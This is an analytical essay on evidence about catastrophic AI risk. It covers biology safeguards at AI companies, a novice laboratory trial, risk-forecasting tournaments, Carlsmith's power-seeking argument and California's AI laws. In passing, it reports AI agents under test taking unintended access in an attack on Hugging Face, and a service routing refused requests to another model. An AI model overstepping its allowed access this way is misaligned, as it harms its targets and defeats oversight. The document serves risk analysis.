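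OpenAI first took a precaution of this kind in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, a report on the model's risks, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* points out that the agent did appear riskier than earlier models on some safety tests. OpenAI therefore made the agent refuse suspicious requests and set up systems to flag others for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave a version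 of GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason.

The security nonprofit NTI praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. The decision was sensible if the safeguards had only minor drawbacks and the possible harm was enormous. But the "High" rating then means that OpenAI couldn't rule out a dangerous ability in the model. Readers who take it as a finding that the model has that ability will overestimate what OpenAI knew.

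Anthropic had reasoned similarly two months earlier. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company reported that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help would-be weapon makers, so it applied stronger safeguards. Its tests included trials of planning to acquire a weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and questions about biology.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards distinguish two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel ones. According to hugobowne's notes in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time and was good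 at combining knowledge from different fields. In September, Anthropic judged, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

The distinction is useful because the two thresholds concern different people. A novice might need help with every step towards a known weapon, whereas an expert team working on a new one might lack only a single specialist. A filter that blocks the novice's questions may still allow the team's. Anthropic found that its filter allowed most of the work in two of its five cases, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons and the researchers in those cases were studying new compounds.

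The CB-2 judgement also depends on wording that Anthropic changed in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" with novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant uplift (extra ability to do harm) to relevant groups but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But a model that may provide significant uplift would have been hard to place below the old threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that one.

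Outsiders also have trouble checking the judgement. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive evaluations that are hard for others to repeat. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of dated from May.

### The trial with 153 novices

Most of the evidence behind these decisions concerned what questions models could answer or what people could plan with them. A novice with a good plan may still fail at the laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested performance at the bench in a randomised controlled trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The chatbots'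 safety filters were off.

The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a lesson on using chatbots. They attempted five tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure of success.

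| Measure | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was well within chance (P = 0.759), and two more successes would have put that group ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

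Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that chatbots double the odds of success and that they make no difference. A statistically non-significant result had a 64% chance of occurring if chatbots double the odds and at least a 95% chance if they make no difference, so the probability of doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for tripling gives about 22%. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. At the internet group's success rate, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

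The other measures suggest that the chatbots helped a little. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that chatbots helped at all. But Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the result depends on how the model combines different kinds of tasks, so it deserves less trust than a measure fixed in advance.

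More people in the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The chatbot group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had more time, but the main measure can't show this.

The participants may have been held back partly because manual skills are easier to learn by watching; both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over time, the chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the other group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. On the most technical planning task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognise as wrong. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that those scores overstate what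 a beginner can do with the same model.

### From mid-2025 models to newer ones

OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the participants never used a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Whether the result holds for newer models is easier to judge from the steps where participants got stuck than from general comparisons of models. Newer models are most likely to remove the obstacle of wrong technical answers, and anyone with the trial's questions could check this in a few days. Better answers alone wouldn't give a beginner manual skill, although a chatbot that could watch and correct their work might.

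Some features of the trial would make it overstate the danger from a publicly released model. Unlike an outsider with a public chatbot, the participants were given a laboratory and materials, never had to combine the separate tasks into a single project, and used chatbots without safety filters.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites more recent controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a frontier model. This supports the claim that models give useful help, but it does not show that the help removes the obstacles Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory, because a novice can write a better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

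Laboratory trials also take much longer than developing a new model. This trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly said that testing lags behind what models can do. A company that waited for a trial of its current model would usually be releasing the next one by the time the results arrived.

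### Hansson's tests for mere possibility

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a way to judge such arguments while writing about nanotechnology. His paper *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion solely from the fact that an action could have a certain result. In the negative form, the argument is that A can lead to B, B should not happen, and so nobody should do A.

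Hansson thinks these arguments are sometimes sound. If someone at an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to point it at his own head and pull the trigger for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can make such an argument against almost anything, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

**The test of alternative effects** is whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. Suppose A is releasing a model that is good at biology. The model might help someone make a weapon, but it might also help someone develop a vaccine, and nobody has shown that the first is more likely. The argument against releasing the model at all is therefore weak. If A is releasing the model without a filter on the most dangerous questions, the argument against A is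 much stronger, because most medical research doesn't need answers to those questions. But some does, and Anthropic concedes that a filter can't reliably distinguish good purposes from bad ones when the science is the same. It proposes to give verified researchers wider access, which would preserve more of the benefit.

**The test of alternative causes** is whether B is just as plausible without A. The internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' trial provides an experimental version. Five of its 76 members completed the core tasks with no chatbot, so some novices can manage them without AI. If chatbots added nothing, the danger would be no reason to restrict them. Given the trial's results, a modest effect is still more likely than none, so the argument for restricting chatbots holds, but only in proportion to that effect.

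The same test raises a difficulty for a company acting alone. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a service took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's model. If another company will answer the question, one company's refusal may achieve little. This is a better argument for common rules than for abandoning the safeguards. It also favours measures that work whether someone learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House released a policy on 5 November 2026 requiring everyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order. Such checks aren't sufficient, however, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense considers screening orders against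 lists of known dangers increasingly inadequate.

Hansson meant his tests for situations in which no meaningful probabilities are available. Biological misuse of AI no longer quite fits this description, because researchers now have measurements of how much models help. They still lack good figures for how many people would try, so part of the argument still rests on what could happen rather than how likely it is.

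### Can precaution justify anything?

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should act against serious threats before they have proof. Critics say it can justify any restriction, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe bad enough to make the restriction seem worthwhile. The principle can also contradict itself. A model's filter might block the scientist who would have stopped the next pandemic, so precaution would seem to forbid both the model and the filter.

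*Five charges against the precautionary principle*, by Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, defends the principle against charges including that it is absolutist and ill-defined. Ahteensuu (2007) separates the claim that the principle itself is flawed from the claim that it shouldn't govern a particular decision. The objection about imagined catastrophes is strong against a principle that requires action on every possibility, but much weaker against a safeguard whose supporters can name the mechanism, test some of its steps and work out the cost.

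Even when an attack could be catastrophic, whether a safeguard is worth adopting depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much harm it does. Suppose that an attack would kill a million people and that a filter reduces the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The filter then saves ten lives a year on average. If it also delays medical research enough to cause 50 deaths a year, it does more harm than good. If it instead reduces the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it saves 1,000 lives a year on average and is easily worth the delay. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

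Safeguards adopted as a precaution should also come with a rule for when to relax them. Both companies first strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous, but no trial can completely rule out a small effect. A company could announce in advance that it would relax a filter if, for example, a large trial showed that its model raised novices' chances by no more than a fifth. The 2025 trial fell far short of that standard, with an upper limit of 2.62 times. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. With a rule announced beforehand, outsiders could check whether new evidence justified such a change.

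## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the use of evidence in forecasts

Whether a biology filter or any other precaution is worth its drawbacks depends partly on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, made one of the most thorough attempts to estimate such probabilities. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. About half were experts on these subjects. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead.

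### How the tournament worked

Participants made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers over four stages. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. But accuracy is hard to reward on questions about extinction because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, nobody can collect a prize if the world ends. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) had already argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because the answers come too late for forecasters to learn from them.

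For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers hoped that participants would have to think carefully about a question to predict what other careful forecasters would conclude.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

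| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters the upper quartile was 1% and the lower one was close to zero. (The 6% and 1% that people sometimes quote from the tournament are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

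Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they weren't a random sample of their field. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% forecast therefore comes from a small group of people who were willing to spend months debating existential risks.

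The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, although that fifth contained only five experts. The lower figures would deserve more trust if skill at this task, known as reciprocal scoring, correlated with accuracy about the distant future, but nobody has been able to check whether it does. The superforecasters' advantage at the task came entirely from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known what their friends thought.

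### Why the two sides stayed apart

Four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions so distant that they will never be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

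*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, started with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, started at 0.10%. After eight weeks the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

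Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Disbelief in powerful AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly expected everything to take longer. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

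The groups also differed over what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The groups therefore disagreed about how much weight to give general claims relative to incident knowledge, and more discussion of either kind of evidence would not settle that disagreement.

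The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The answer to the crux that best brought the groups together would be expected to narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. *Conditional Trees*, a later project by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, collected 75 more such questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

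### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
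|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four forecasts. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent. They are far from independent, since a single mistake about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts less accurate.

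This evidence also concerns what AI can do rather than how dangerous it is. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is arriving early therefore has reason to raise their extinction estimate several-fold, but it would still be well below the experts' estimate.

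Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these questions was also not clearly correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. So far, these results don't help in choosing between the risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

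### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for forecasts of human extinction.

**Induction** relies on past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but a forecaster can't infer from these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

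Deduction relies on a trustworthy model. Sherlock Holmes can state the exact odds of catching a thief because he knows the thief is searching six plaster busts for one jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining deduction with extrapolation. They extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to large ones, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no model is nearly as good.

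That leaves only **subjective judgement**. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. The upper-quartile estimate among experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. Such judgements can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts may be less affected by wording, but nobody seems to have tested this.

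The division is useful, though people rarely use one method alone. The precursor scores for nuclear reactors combined all three, and critics could identify the step they rejected. Extinction forecasts would be easier to assess if forecasters set out their steps in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is not such a reason. This is persuasive for restrictive measures such as a ban on releasing a model's weights. But they then say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if nobody can forecast such things, and the objection seems right. They answer a related point by saying that whoever wants the restriction must carry the burden of proof.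 That is a defensible rule for a free society, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated small risk

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare events. If they are right, that record gives little reason to trust the forecaster's prediction of a rare event when no argument supports it.

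Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The scorer uses the logarithm of the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened. If ε is the floor, here 0.01, the cautious forecaster goes wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions and loses very little on each, so the average loss over all questions is proportional to ε². Luck, meanwhile, makes the average score over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). For the loss to stand out from the luck, N has to be of the order of

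1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions.

With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the loss is proportional to ε³ and N rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration from a track record.

That is too strong, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. On the logarithmic score, the average loss is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about ε/2, or 0.005. For 95% confidence, the number of questions is then roughly

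(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000.

Only about 1,100 of those questions would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest do not help expose the cautious forecaster. A tournament limited to such unlikely events could therefore do so with about 1,100 questions. That is a lot of work, but an organisation could do it within a few years.

Even so, the result would show only that a forecaster exaggerates the chance of events such as coups and bank failures. To apply it to forecasts about AI and extinction, one would have to assume that the forecaster exaggerates those too. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still holds, although their arithmetic overstates the problem by a factor of about 100,000.

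They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But they acknowledge in a note that a forecaster who is unsure between several values does best by reporting the average of those values. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should report about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure but is the correct probability given that uncertainty.

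### What the numbers are still good for

People who defend these forecasts reply that calling a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number is still a forecast, and readers will disagree about what it means. Numbers have the same problem to some extent, but they can make the disagreement visible. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

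Numbers also help people check whether their opinions are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise that extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000. The sceptic has to change at least one of them, and might never have noticed the conflict using only words like "very unlikely".

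Another defence is that changes in a crowd's estimate are informative even if its level isn't. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still sure that it wouldn't. The invasion began on 24 February. But unlike forecasters of extinction, those forecasters could watch troops gathering, had earlier invasions for comparison, and found out within weeks whether they were right.

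The defenders reasonably hope that short-term accuracy will reveal whom to trust about the long term, but the tournament's results so far don't support this. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a government shouldn't put 3%, or 0.38%, into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement. They are less convincing when they call the exercise a charade, because it produced a result that a minister can use without knowing whose forecast is right. Experts and superforecasters disagreed eightfold about the probability of extinction, but both would give AI the largest share of extra money for reducing existential risks.

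### Carlsmith's estimate as a forecast from theory

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made an unusually explicit theoretical forecast in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | Tests of ability |
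| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Sales and use |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Experiments, and incidents in training or use |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | A very large incident |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Incidents, but only indirectly |
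| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral argument |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the total doesn't take a dramatic change of mind. If each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, the result is already just over 10%.

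Carlsmith's argument has a deductive structure, but its six probabilities are his own judgements. The structure lets critics say which premise is wrong and ask how an incident would change the probability of each. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears mainly on the third premise, since it showed agents with useful abilities taking access that their developer had not intended. If the attack raised that premise's probability from 40% to 60%, the overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. The attack bears less on the fourth premise, because the agents were taking a test and did far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

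Incidents of this kind can support the argument only up to a point. If events proved the first four premises beyond doubt, the total would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, and the remaining uncertainty would mostly be about whether people could still regain control. Lesser incidents provide some evidence about that, but people can interpret it either way, as they did after Davis-Besse. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked, which suggests that a worse failure might also go unnoticed, but Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents within two days. An incident could even lower the fifth probability by frightening people into taking precautions, which is roughly how some of the concerned participants reacted to GPT-4. No incident could provide evidence about the last premise, because it is a judgement about what would make the future a disaster.

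Carlsmith's method multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so it leaves out the risk from catastrophes that could happen without all six being true, such as those caused by deliberate misuse. The probabilities are also easy to get wrong, because each is conditional on all the earlier premises. To estimate the fifth, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and judge how well people would cope in that world rather than in today's.

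### Why survivors have no record of extinction

Forecasters who prefer records to theory can study past car crashes and reactor accidents, but they can't observe a past human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the consequences of this gap in the record in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions.

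Let P be the probability that a certain kind of disaster happened during some period, and Q the probability that observers survive it. Among all the possible histories in which observers exist at the end, the share with such a disaster in the past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50%, the survivors see the following:

| Chance of surviving the disaster (Q) | Survivors with the disaster in their past |
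|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

The record is almost accurate for disasters that nearly everyone survives. For disasters that kill everyone nine times out of ten, the recorded frequency is less than a fifth of the true one, and disasters that always kill everyone are absent from the record, however often they occur. Philosophers still disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some hold that it is, because survival was more probable in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Others reply that survivors were bound to find that they had survived, so the fact should not reassure them.

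The dispute currently makes little practical difference for AI. Highly capable systems have existed for only a few years, so even someone who counts survival as evidence has little evidence from it. The same effect could distort records of near misses, but only for events that came very close to causing extinction. If events of some kind each have a 1% chance of causing extinction, people will survive to record about 99% of them. Analysts can therefore learn from smaller failures, as nuclear engineers did from precursors.

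### Belief and plausibility

Part of the trouble with a single probability is that 25% could mean "I have good evidence, and it points to one chance in four" or "I hardly know anything". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating the two with an existing branch of mathematics known as Dempster–Shafer theory. An expert divides a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

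Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Belief measures the evidence in favour, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against. Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who judges by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

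Turning over a fourth side shows how new evidence works in this system:

| Fourth side | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still hidden | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Star | 2/6 | 4/6 | 1/2 |
| Blank | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/4 |

A star raises only belief, and a blank lowers only plausibility. Like a star, an incident report can strengthen the case that something will happen, but it can't make the outcome more plausible to someone who had no evidence against it.

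Lohn applies this to the two groups from 2023, whose initial medians were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The groups might still have had the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics assigned 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 against it and 0.5 to ignorance, and the concerned group assigned 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, the formula gives exactly those two medians. The groups would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this way, and nobody asked them whether they did. The concerned group's faith in long theoretical arguments suggests that their belief in catastrophe was higher.

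The example also shows a weakness in the formula for probability, which is that it ignores I. The concerned group's 25% would be based on 0.2% of the total. If they split their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which is at least as natural, they would get almost 50%.

Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, based on independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their joint belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.03, agree against it with weight 0.68 and conflict with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict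 as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The joint belief therefore varies about tenfold depending on assumptions that the experts may never have stated. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes and that belief may be no easier to estimate than probability.

Lohn wants policymakers to ask every expert how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, which is probably the simplest and most useful part of the proposal. Plausibility, however, is close to 1 for anything that nobody understands. A warning with high plausibility and almost no belief behind it is therefore what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument, and it should have to pass his tests before anyone acts on it.

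### What the sceptics said would change their minds

The tournament's forecasts date from 2022 and those of the follow-up from 2023, so neither can reflect the incidents of 2026. But the sceptics said in advance what would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the sceptics gave this a probability of about 1%, and that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

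These figures explain why even a good crux was expected to close so little of the gap. The sceptics would have multiplied their odds by ten in response to such a finding, but they thought it would almost certainly not occur. If it has not occurred by 2030, the figures imply that their estimate should fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle that question, because the outside investigators did not conclude that the agents could copy themselves and survive attempts to switch them off. But the sceptics also ranked demonstrations of harmful power-seeking among the evidence that would matter most to them, and the attack comes closer to being one. By their own account, they should now be somewhat more worried, though less so if they think the agents were only trying to get a score.

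The institute could test this by asking the same 22 people the old questions again. It would have to ask them separately, before they heard one another's answers. Both groups had said that learning their peers had changed their minds would be one of the most informative things they could learn, so a single attack might otherwise change each person's forecast twice, once directly and once through the other forecasters' changed views.

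## California's frontier AI law: what counts as evidence and as an incident

A governor has to sign or veto a bill on the evidence available at the time, while a forecaster can revise a probability whenever new evidence arrives. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes that no AI model had yet caused. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their precautions and report certain failures to the state. Legislators had to define which failures count as incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face tested their definition about six months after the law took effect.

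### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

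Opponents pointed out that nothing of the kind had happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. In his veto message, Newsom asked for practices "rooted in science and fact" and for rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also worried that a threshold based on size would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't asking for a record of disasters. The analysis he wanted would itself be partly a forecast, because it had to cover where capabilities were heading.

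Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In their June 2025 report, they counted experiments, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. They recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment of models and a system for reporting adverse events.

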